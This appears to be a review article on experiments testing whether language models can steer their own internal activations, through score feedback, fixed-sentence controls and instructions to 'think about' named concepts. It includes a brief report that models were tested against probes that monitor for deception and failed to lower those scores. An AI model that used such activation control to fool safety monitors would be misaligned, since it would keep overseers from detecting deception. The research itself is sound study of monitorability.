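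The first experiment used five models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3.1-32B. Each model wrote sentences for all five as subjects, including itself. The first message contained instructions to write one sentence of 10 to 20 words per turn and to make the score as high, or as low, as possible. The first sentence was fixed and scored near 50 for every subject, and the writer then had 19 attempts. The subject processed each sentence together with the whole conversation before it, so it had the same instructions and earlier scores as the writer.

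In one session, Qwen3.5-27B was trying to raise a score based on its own activations. The opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. The model's next sentence, about the secrets of an ancient library, scored 78. It kept to that theme and wrote about a glowing artifact that whispered ancient secrets, but the score dropped to 21, so the score was not measuring whether the text was a mystery story.

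Every real session has a control session with the same writer, subject, opening sentence and instructions, in which the scores are random whole numbers from 0 to 100. The effect of the feedback is the difference between the two:

effect = readout in the real session − readout in the random session

If the readout ends at 70 with real scores and at 55 with random ones, the effect is 15, because the random session's 5-point rise above 50 is subtracted. When the instruction is to lower the score, the researchers reverse the sign, so a positive effect always means movement in the requested direction. The experiment had 168,000 sessions, one with real scores and one with random scores for each combination of 25 model pairs, 42 readouts, 20 opening sentences, two instructions, and two versions of the prompt, one of which explains the score.

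An established test of privileged access compares a model with an outsider who has the same information. Song and colleagues applied this test to temperature. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder's team controlled for general ability by choosing a stronger model as the outsider. If the weaker model still predicts itself better, greater ability is unlikely to be the reason. Baldelli and colleagues instead estimated each model's ability from how well it wrote for others.

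### Predicting how well a model should do on itself

A good writer will move its own score a long way even without access to its activations, and so will a subject whose score is easy to move. To allow for both, the researchers assume that the effect of a writer on a different subject is a sum:

effect = average + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

They find the values that best fit the 20 pairs in which the writer and the subject are different models. The formula then predicts what each model should achieve on itself. The diagonal excess, named after the diagonal of the writer-by-subject grid, is what remains:

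diagonal excess = observed effect on itself − predicted effect on itself

An invented example with three models shows how this works. The numbers are effects in points:

| Writer | Subject A | Subject B | Subject C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ? | 13 | 13 |
| B | 10 | ? | 7 |
| C | 4 | 1 | ? |

The six known effects average 8. The fitted values for A, B and C are +6, 0 and −6 for skill, and +2, −1 and −1 for susceptibility. For example, A writing for B gives 8 + 6 − 1 = 13. The prediction for A writing for itself is 8 + 6 + 2 = 16. If A moves its own score by 16 points, its excess is zero, even though 16 is more than A achieves on B or C and more than either achieves on A. A researcher who compared only those numbers would wrongly conclude that A has an advantage on itself. An observed effect of 21 would give an excess of 5, which would be evidence that A uses its activations to choose sentences.

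Predictions can also be negative. If the formula predicted −3 for a model that did not move its score, the model would get an excess of 3 for doing nothing. The researchers therefore replace negative predictions with zero, which makes the test slightly stricter.

If the subject changes how it processes sentences, it will do so for every writer, so the fit will count the change as susceptibility rather than as part of the excess.

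### Skilled writers move everyone's scores

By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own 42 readouts an average of 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. Without the other subjects for comparison, these two models would seem to have impressive control over quantities that hardly anyone could guess.

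But Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B moved the other subjects' readouts by similar amounts. The additive formula predicted their effects on their own readouts, and no model had a diagonal excess significantly above zero. In Baldelli and colleagues' plot of observed against predicted effects, the points for models writing for themselves fall on both sides of the prediction, within the spread of the other pairs. A writer can evidently learn from a few scores which sentences move an obscure readout, even another model's.

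The writers' behaviour suggests that they moved their readouts partly by repeating sentences that scored well, which would preserve a gain. Qwen3.5-27B repeated its previous sentence word for word in 28.5 per cent of turns and Gemma-4-31B in 21.6 per cent, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 1.8 per cent and OLMo-3.1-32B never did. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B repeated itself in 14.9 per cent of turns and failed to move its own readouts. These percentages also include the random sessions, where repeating a sentence could not have helped.

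The experiment is better at ruling out a large advantage than a small one. It included only five models, and only two of them could move their own scores, so there are just two cases for testing whether a capable writer does better on itself. The additive formula may also be wrong, because a writer that cannot move any score will fail on easy and hard subjects alike. This suggests that skill and susceptibility should multiply rather than add.

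This could hide a real advantage. Suppose models A and B can move an ordinary subject by 10 points, three other models can move nobody, and A's score moves only half as far as the other models' scores. With no access to its activations, A would move itself by 5 points. The additive formula, fitted to the 20 pairs of different models, predicts 8.75 points, so A could have a true advantage of 3 points and still show a negative excess. The problem is probably modest in the real data, because the two skilled writers moved the other subjects about as far as they moved themselves, but a model with no significant excess may still have access to its activations.

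The grid also limits how much of the movement could come from changed processing. When Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B wrote the text, no subject's readouts moved, including those of Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Gemma and Qwen had the same instructions and received the scores, so if they could shift their activations by 10 or 20 points while processing any sentence, they should have done so here too. An effect of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed.

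### One sentence and two opposite instructions

To look for such a small effect, Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, but prefilled it at every turn so that the model generated nothing. Two sessions with the same sentence and instructions could then differ only in the numbers displayed. The researchers used 40 sentences and 30 turns, and added Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-12B to the original five models.

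Real scores can affect a model in ways that have nothing to do with control. With the sentence fixed, they change little from turn to turn, while random scores jump about, and a model might process a sentence differently after a steady run of numbers. The researchers therefore compare the two instructions:

objective difference = effect when told to raise the score − effect when told to lower it

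Here the effect keeps its original sign, so a fall counts as negative. Two invented models show what the subtraction does:

| | Told to raise | Told to lower | Objective difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to steady scores, no control | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Same reaction, some control | +1.7 | −0.1 | 1.8 |

Testing only the instruction to raise the score would make the first model appear successful. Training people in both directions, as in the experiment with faces, avoids the same problem. Testing both instructions was necessary here because real scores shifted the readouts in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B the same way whether the instruction was to raise or lower the score.

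Comparing instructions also removes a weakness of the earlier test, in which just reacting to the displayed digits could be mistaken for control. Here the same readout produces the same number whichever way the model is told to move it.

At the last turn, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest objective difference, 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B with 0.4. All three differences were statistically significant. The other seven models had differences within 0.2 points of zero.

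These effects are tiny. If scores on the reference sentences follow a bell curve, 100 points cover about 4.7 standard deviations, so 1.8 points are about 0.08 standard deviations. The raw scores understate the gap with free writing, because the objective difference adds the effects of two instructions, while the 11 points for Qwen3.5-27B measure movement in one requested direction. If that model did about equally well in both directions, its objective difference in free writing was around 22 points, or 12 times the 1.8 points. For Gemma-4-31B, the same calculation gives 48 points in free writing, compared with 0.4.

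The experiment could detect such small effects because it compared each sentence with itself. This removes the wide differences between sentences, which hide small shifts in Ji-An and colleagues' implicit control. That makes it the best evidence so far that some models can change how they process fixed text in response to a score. However, the three cases are not fully independent, since the two clearest results come from successive Qwen models of the same size.

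How the effect arises is unknown. In the two Qwen models it appeared within the first few turns and persisted, whereas in Gemma-4-31B it appeared only near the end. A gradual search for the right direction should produce steady improvement, and three or four scores cannot identify one direction among thousands. The early effect therefore looks more like a quick response to the first scores than the slow learning of people in a scanner. The researchers suggest intervening on the activations to trace how the displayed digits influence them.

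### Which readouts moved

Most of the effect in the two Qwen models came from readouts two thirds of the way through the model, while those at one third barely moved. Ji-An and colleagues also found that control grew with depth, but Aoki and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Because the rescaling measures each readout against its own normal range, the weak effect at one third does not simply reflect smaller variation in the earlier layers.

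Part of the explanation may be the same as for implicit control, where information from earlier tokens takes several layers to become useful. But a layer one third of the way up the model is well beyond the two-layer minimum, so the information can reach it. Because the experiment tested only two depths, it can't show where control begins or whether it is even stronger near the output.

The average over 42 readouts understates the effect at the deeper layer. If the 19 readouts at that layer accounted for the whole effect in Qwen3.5-27B, they moved by about 4 points on average.

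It is much harder to say which kinds of readout a model can control. Baldelli and colleagues plot results for every readout but draw a conclusion only about depth. They leave open which functions of the activations are controllable, and why. They also observed small drifts on individual readouts, both in the instructed direction and against it, and trust only sustained effects that remain after averaging.

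A rough calculation suggests that the concept probes don't account for the whole effect. Only three of them are at the deeper layer. For those three alone to produce an average of 1.8 over all 42 readouts, each would have had to move by about 25 points, or 1.2 standard deviations. Every effect that Aoki and colleagues measured on such probes was below 0.5. Their models and measure were different, so this is only a plausibility argument, but it makes it likely that some readouts without an obvious meaning moved too. That would differ modestly from the findings of Ji-An and colleagues, whose models had little control over such directions.

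For low-variance directions, however, one point on the rescaled score corresponds to a very small change in the activations. A model could move a readout from the 1,000–2,999 band by 4 points while its activations hardly changed. The scale measures how far a model moved a score relative to its normal variation, which is what matters to anyone using the score, but not how large an internal change the model produced.

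### Telling the model how the score works

In half of the sessions, the prompt said that the score came from the subject's activations, gave the approximate depth, and described the readout in a sentence, for example as alignment with "a fixed direction lying among principal components 200 to 1000". If models fail because they don't know that the score comes from their activations, this explanation should help them.

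With the sentence fixed, including an explanation made no difference to the two Qwen models. Gemma-4-31B, however, showed an effect at the last turn only in the sessions with an explanation. Its figure of 0.4 is an average over sessions with and without one, so the effect with an explanation was probably closer to 0.8.

The explanations differ greatly in how useful they could be. For a sentiment probe, the description in effect tells the model to make its activations more positive, which it might be able to do without any scores. For a random mixture of components, the description is accurate but gives the model nothing to act on, just as telling someone that a disc depends on 239 voxels in V1 and V2 would not tell them what to think about. Only 6 of the 42 readouts come from concept probes, so the average is weak evidence about whether knowing the concept helps a model. Aoki and colleagues'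 explanation also did not name the concept, and it did not improve their results.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried the fixed-sentence method against probes that monitor models for deception and five other concepts. On average across these probes, no model lowered the score when instructed to.

### Why the control sessions used random numbers

In human studies, a common form of sham feedback replays another person's scores. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy*, a plan for a trial in borderline personality disorder, explains that this gives both groups the same amount of apparent success, which can affect motivation and expectations. Artificial signals are also common. Of nine sham-controlled studies in *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback*, a review of training that measures blood oxygen with light, five used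 artificial signals and four replayed someone else's.

The control's random numbers from 0 to 100 average 50, close to the starting readouts of the sentences the researchers chose, but they vary much more than the real scores. A real session might show 52, 53 and 52 where its control shows 7, 91 and 34. Subtracting the results under one instruction from those under the other removes any reaction to this variation that is the same under both, but not one that depends on the instruction. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude such a reaction. For example, a model told to raise the score might treat a 91 as success and process the next sentence differently from a model told to lower it. To produce a false result, these reactions would have to favour the requested direction on average across 42 very different readouts. That seems unlikely, but an effect of one or two points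 leaves little margin for error.

The researchers considered three ways to make the control scores more realistic. When the sentence is fixed, replaying a session's own scores would always give an effect of zero, because the model processes the same text in the same way each time and the replay would be identical to the original. The researchers rejected replaying scores from a different sentence because the choice of sentence would be arbitrary, and shuffling a session's own scores because it would take too much computation.

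Only the first of these reasons is fully convincing. The choice of donor is arbitrary in human studies too, and researchers handle it by pairing people at random. The number of extra sessions that shuffling requires depends on the condition. Without an explanation of the score, one random session can serve as the control for all 42 readouts, so each model needed only 640 control sessions (40 sentences, two instructions and eight repetitions). Shuffled scores would have required a separate session for every readout, at least 3,360 per model. In the condition with an explanation, the experiment already included separate controls for every readout, 10,080 per model. Using shuffled scores there would have taken about the same amount of computation, and it would have shown whether the small effects remain when the control scores are as steady as the real ones.

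## Telling a model which concept to think about

A model that fails to move its score in a neurofeedback experiment may not have found the right direction in its activations, or may have been unable to move along it. Explaining the scoring rule rarely helped, but most explanations did not name a concept the model could act on.

Researchers can name the concept so that the model doesn't have to search for it. For example, they tell a model to think about bread while it copies an unrelated sentence, and measure whether its activations move toward the direction for bread.

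### Copying a sentence while thinking of something else

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine versions of Anthropic's Claude. The test needs a direction for each word, which Lindsey calls a concept vector. To get one for "aquariums", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for the same request with 100 other words. If the activations were only three numbers, (5, 1, 2) for aquariums and (2, 1, 2) on average, the concept vector would be (3, 0, 0). The subtraction removes what such requests have in common and leaves what is particular to aquariums.

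Lindsey then asked the model to copy a sentence and, while copying, either to think about aquariums or not to think about them. At every token of the copy, Lindsey computed the cosine between the activations and the concept vector, and compared it with the cosines for unrelated words. Both prompts contain the word "aquariums" and the model writes the same sentence either way, so any difference in the cosines between the two conditions must come from how the model processes the sentence.

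When told to think about the word, all nine models represented it more strongly than unrelated words, and more strongly than when told not to think about it. The effect varied widely with the sentence and the word. Within a sentence, it spiked on some tokens with no obvious pattern.

The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the model and narrowed near the end. It was usually larger in older and less capable models. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still stronger than those of unrelated words at the last layer, which the model uses to choose the next token. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had fallen back to the level of unrelated words by then. Lindsey suggests that the older models had something like an impulse to say the word, and that the newer ones kept the word silent.

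Lindsey also raises a simpler possible cause of the fall in the newer models. A model that assigns a very high probability to its next token may represent that token so strongly that everything else in its activations is small by comparison. Suppose that the component along the aquarium direction stays at 3 while an unrelated component at right angles to it grows from 0 to 4. The length of the activation vector rises from 3 to 5, so the cosine drops from 1 to 0.6 even though the aquarium component is as strong as before.

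Promising Opus 4.1 a reward ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") worked about as well as giving it an instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller gap or none.

A model could do all this without monitoring its activations, since attention would probably carry some trace of "aquariums" to the copied sentence anyway. Lindsey proposes that an instruction or a reward marks the word as worth more attention, which models may have learned to do because people ask them to write about particular topics. Lindsey also accepts that the shift may be a by-product of preparing to write about aquariums, as in implicit control, although the prompt tells the model to write only the sentence.

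### A benchmark for 25 models

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) turned the copying task into a benchmark. The researchers tested 25 models with public weights, from seven families and with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They told each model to copy 50 neutral sentences while thinking about each of ten concepts, including bread, denim and deserts. They kept a trial only if the copy closely matched the original.

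They measured the projection onto the concept vector instead of the cosine, so an unrelated component at right angles could not pull the result down. For one concept at one layer, the size of the effect is

d′ = (average projection with the instruction − average projection without it) / spread without it

The spread is the standard deviation across the 50 sentences when the prompt says nothing about the concept. If projections average 2.0 with a spread of 0.5 without the instruction, and 9.0 with it, then d′ is 14. The sensitivity measure from the 2011 vision test has the same symbol, but this measure is closer to Cohen's d, except that it uses the spread of only one condition. The researchers averaged d′ over the ten concepts and reported the result for the layer where the average was largest. Because they picked the best layer, even a model with no control would get a small positive score.

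In 20 of the 25 models d′ was above 5, and the highest value was 16. These values are far larger than any in the neurofeedback experiments, partly because the denominator of d′ is small. Sentences about trains and kites have little to do with bread, so without the instruction their projections onto the bread direction probably vary little. A d′ of 14 therefore doesn't mean that the activations resemble those for a text about bread. When told not to think about the concept, most models lowered the projection to about where it was without any instruction, but hardly below that.

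| Model | Effect of "think about" (d′) | Order of intensities (ρ) | Timing (d′) | Named layer (d′) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 1.00 | 4.82 | 0.027 | 0.538 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.94 | 3.44 | 0.034 | 0.351 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 0.70 | 2.32 | −0.012 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.136 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.002 | 0.072 |

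The overall score combines six measures: the four in the table, suppression, and the effect of "think about" on whichever kind of word it affects least. The researchers convert each measure to a number p, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, and compute

score = 2 × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆)^(1/6) − 1

Because the component scores are multiplied, one weak ability lowers the whole score. A model that did everything else perfectly but could not target a layer would score 0.78, and one that also could not push a concept below its resting level would score 0.59. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.538, close to the highest score possible without those two abilities.

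Size did not predict the score. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest although it is one of the smaller and older models, and within most families the newer models scored lower. The earlier LessWrong test with named concepts also found no clear trend with size. Ordinary training seems to be enough to produce the ability. In two Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

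Copying is easy, so a model might have capacity to spare for thinking about bread. To check, Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials of increasing difficulty while thinking about a concept. They subtracted the average change along 29 concepts that the prompt did not name, to exclude any general disturbance of the activations. The named concept stayed elevated on all but the hardest problems, where the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Accuracy fell from 96 to 11 per cent as the problems got harder, but it fell just as much without the instruction to think about the concept.

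### Strength, timing and layer

Most models could adjust how strongly they represented the concept. The researchers told them to think about it "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, and calculated a rank correlation (ρ) between the requested levels and the projections. ρ is 1 if the projections rise at every step, however slightly, and 0.8 if levels 2 and 3 come out in the wrong order. The average ρ was above 0.9 in 11 models and at least 0.35 in the rest. The phrase "think intensely" was less reliable, and in Mistral Small 3.1 it weakened the representation.

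Models could also roughly control where in the sentence a concept was strongest. They were told to think about it only at the beginning, once in the middle, or only at the end. The researchers compared the projection inside the requested third of the sentence with the projection outside it, then subtracted the same comparison for a plain "think about" instruction. Without that subtraction, a concept that was always strongest at the end could be mistaken for good timing. In Gemma 3 27B, the model they examined most closely, requests for the end worked best. Models failed at finer timing, such as starting after the fourth word or stopping halfway. They raised the concept inside the window but missed its edges by wide margins, some too early and some too late.

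Kowalski and colleagues also told models to think about a concept only on punctuation or only on adjectives, but essentially none of them concentrated it on the requested tokens. Without such instructions, models represented the concept most strongly on punctuation and on words such as "the" and "a". Kowalski and colleagues suspect that these tokens have spare capacity, since a model needs little information to copy them. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) describes the same tendency in models that handle both images and text. The researchers had the models copy a sentence while thinking of an object, and turned the activations at each token into pictures. In one model, 97 of the 105 cases that showed the object came from the word "the".

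The clearest failure was with layers. The researchers told each model to think about the concept only at one layer, giving its number and the total number of layers. They then compared the shift at that layer with the average shift there when they named other layers:

score = (shift at a layer when the prompt names it − average shift there over all named layers) / spread without the instruction

If the projection at layer 40 rises by 3.1 spreads when the prompt names layer 40, and by 3.0 on average over all the layers named, the score is 0.1. Across the 25 models, the scores ranged from −0.035 to 0.054, so naming a different layer had almost no effect on where the concept appeared.

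The structure of the model makes this instruction hard to follow. Each layer adds to a running total, so a concept that layer 20 adds is still there at layer 21 unless a later layer subtracts it. To confine the concept to layer 20, that layer would have to add it and the next would have to remove it. Models also cannot control the earliest layers, as was the case in implicit control. They have little reason to learn the skill, because predicting text never requires them to identify which layer performs a computation. The copying results are consistent with the models being unable to act on the instruction at all. Olmo 3 7B copied acceptably on 68 per cent of the main trials but on 99 per cent of those that named a layer.

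Depth therefore limits control in a way that a model cannot change. In 19 of the 25 models, the effect of the "think about" instruction peaked in the last 15 per cent of the layers, somewhat later than in Lindsey's results. The difference may come from the models or from the measure, since a strong next-token component lowers the cosine but not the projection.

### Imagining one object while describing another

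In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added an image to the task. They showed Gemma 3 27B an image of one object and had it write "This is a photo of a" followed by the object's name. They told it to imagine a second object as it wrote, told it not to think about that second object, or gave no further instruction. They used 150 concepts and built their directions much as Lindsey did.

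At layers 37 to 61 of the model's 62, the activations aligned more with the concept under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95 to 99 per cent of the concepts. For an unrelated concept that neither instruction mentioned, the figure was 35 to 59 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. So the word "imagine" did not simply push the activations toward objects in general. These percentages count concepts and don't show how large the differences were.

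When the researchers instead built directions from the model's activations on pictures of each concept, the figure was 85 to 93 per cent at layers 37 to 53. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one way of defining a concept, although the directions from text and from pictures often point the same way in the later layers.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

A concept vector mixes everything that distinguishes activations about aquariums from activations about other things, and a model may control only some of it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, isolated the part that a model can put into words. They estimated, for every vocabulary token at every layer, the direction that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later in the text. They averaged over 1,000 texts, because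 a direction may lead to a word in one text and not in others. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be made by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how the J-space affects what a model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of one concept's vector with the matching part of another's. The J-space part accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector, rescaled to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent.

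The same small part responds to instructions. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens over a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared first and "seven" at later layers. In the last few layers, the lens switched to the next piece of the copied sentence. Across many trials, the target almost never appeared without an instruction, often appeared after "think about", and sometimes appeared after "ignore".

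Part of this may be priming, since the researchers found that just mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. But priming cannot easily explain "nine" and "seven", because neither number appears in the prompt.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can use information without holding it in the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three places in the passage.

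Gurnee and colleagues report that similar instructions cannot change the patterns outside the J-space that the model uses to represent a text. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), makes the weaker claim that Claude has trouble modulating those patterns.

### Meaning as a limit on control

Llama 3.1 8B gives the clearest contrast between finding which direction to move activations in and moving them. Aoki and colleagues found that it could not reliably change a score when it had to work out what the score measured, but it came first when Kowalski and colleagues named the concept. The earlier failure therefore probably did not come from a general inability to move its activations. The comparison is imperfect because the unexplained scores measured sentiment, morality and truth, while the named concepts were simple things like bread. Kowalski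 and colleagues expect that a concept such as deception may be spread more widely through the activations and be harder to control.

Success at moving a score does not predict success when a model is given a concept's name, either. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, three models reliably moved a score on a fixed sentence. Two of them, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, are near the bottom of the new benchmark. They moved the score so little that this mismatch may not mean much. Kowalski and colleagues suggest another explanation, that newer models may control their activations in ways that a projection onto a concept vector doesn't capture.

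These results fit the advantage that Ji-An and colleagues found for the probe direction, but that advantage has two possible explanations. Models may be able to move their activations only along directions that mean something to them, or they may be able to use many other directions but an experimenter has no way to tell them which one. "Think about bread" gives a model a word to attend to, but no comparable phrase exists for the 512th principal component, so an experiment that works by naming concepts can't test that direction.

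The findings on the J-space favour the idea that meaning limits control itself, though the result is partly a product of the method. The lens looks for directions that lead a model to say particular words, so a request that contains or describes a word should be expected to activate that word's direction. The small effects that Baldelli and colleagues found with a fixed sentence count against a strict limit, since they probably did not come only from scores with an obvious meaning.
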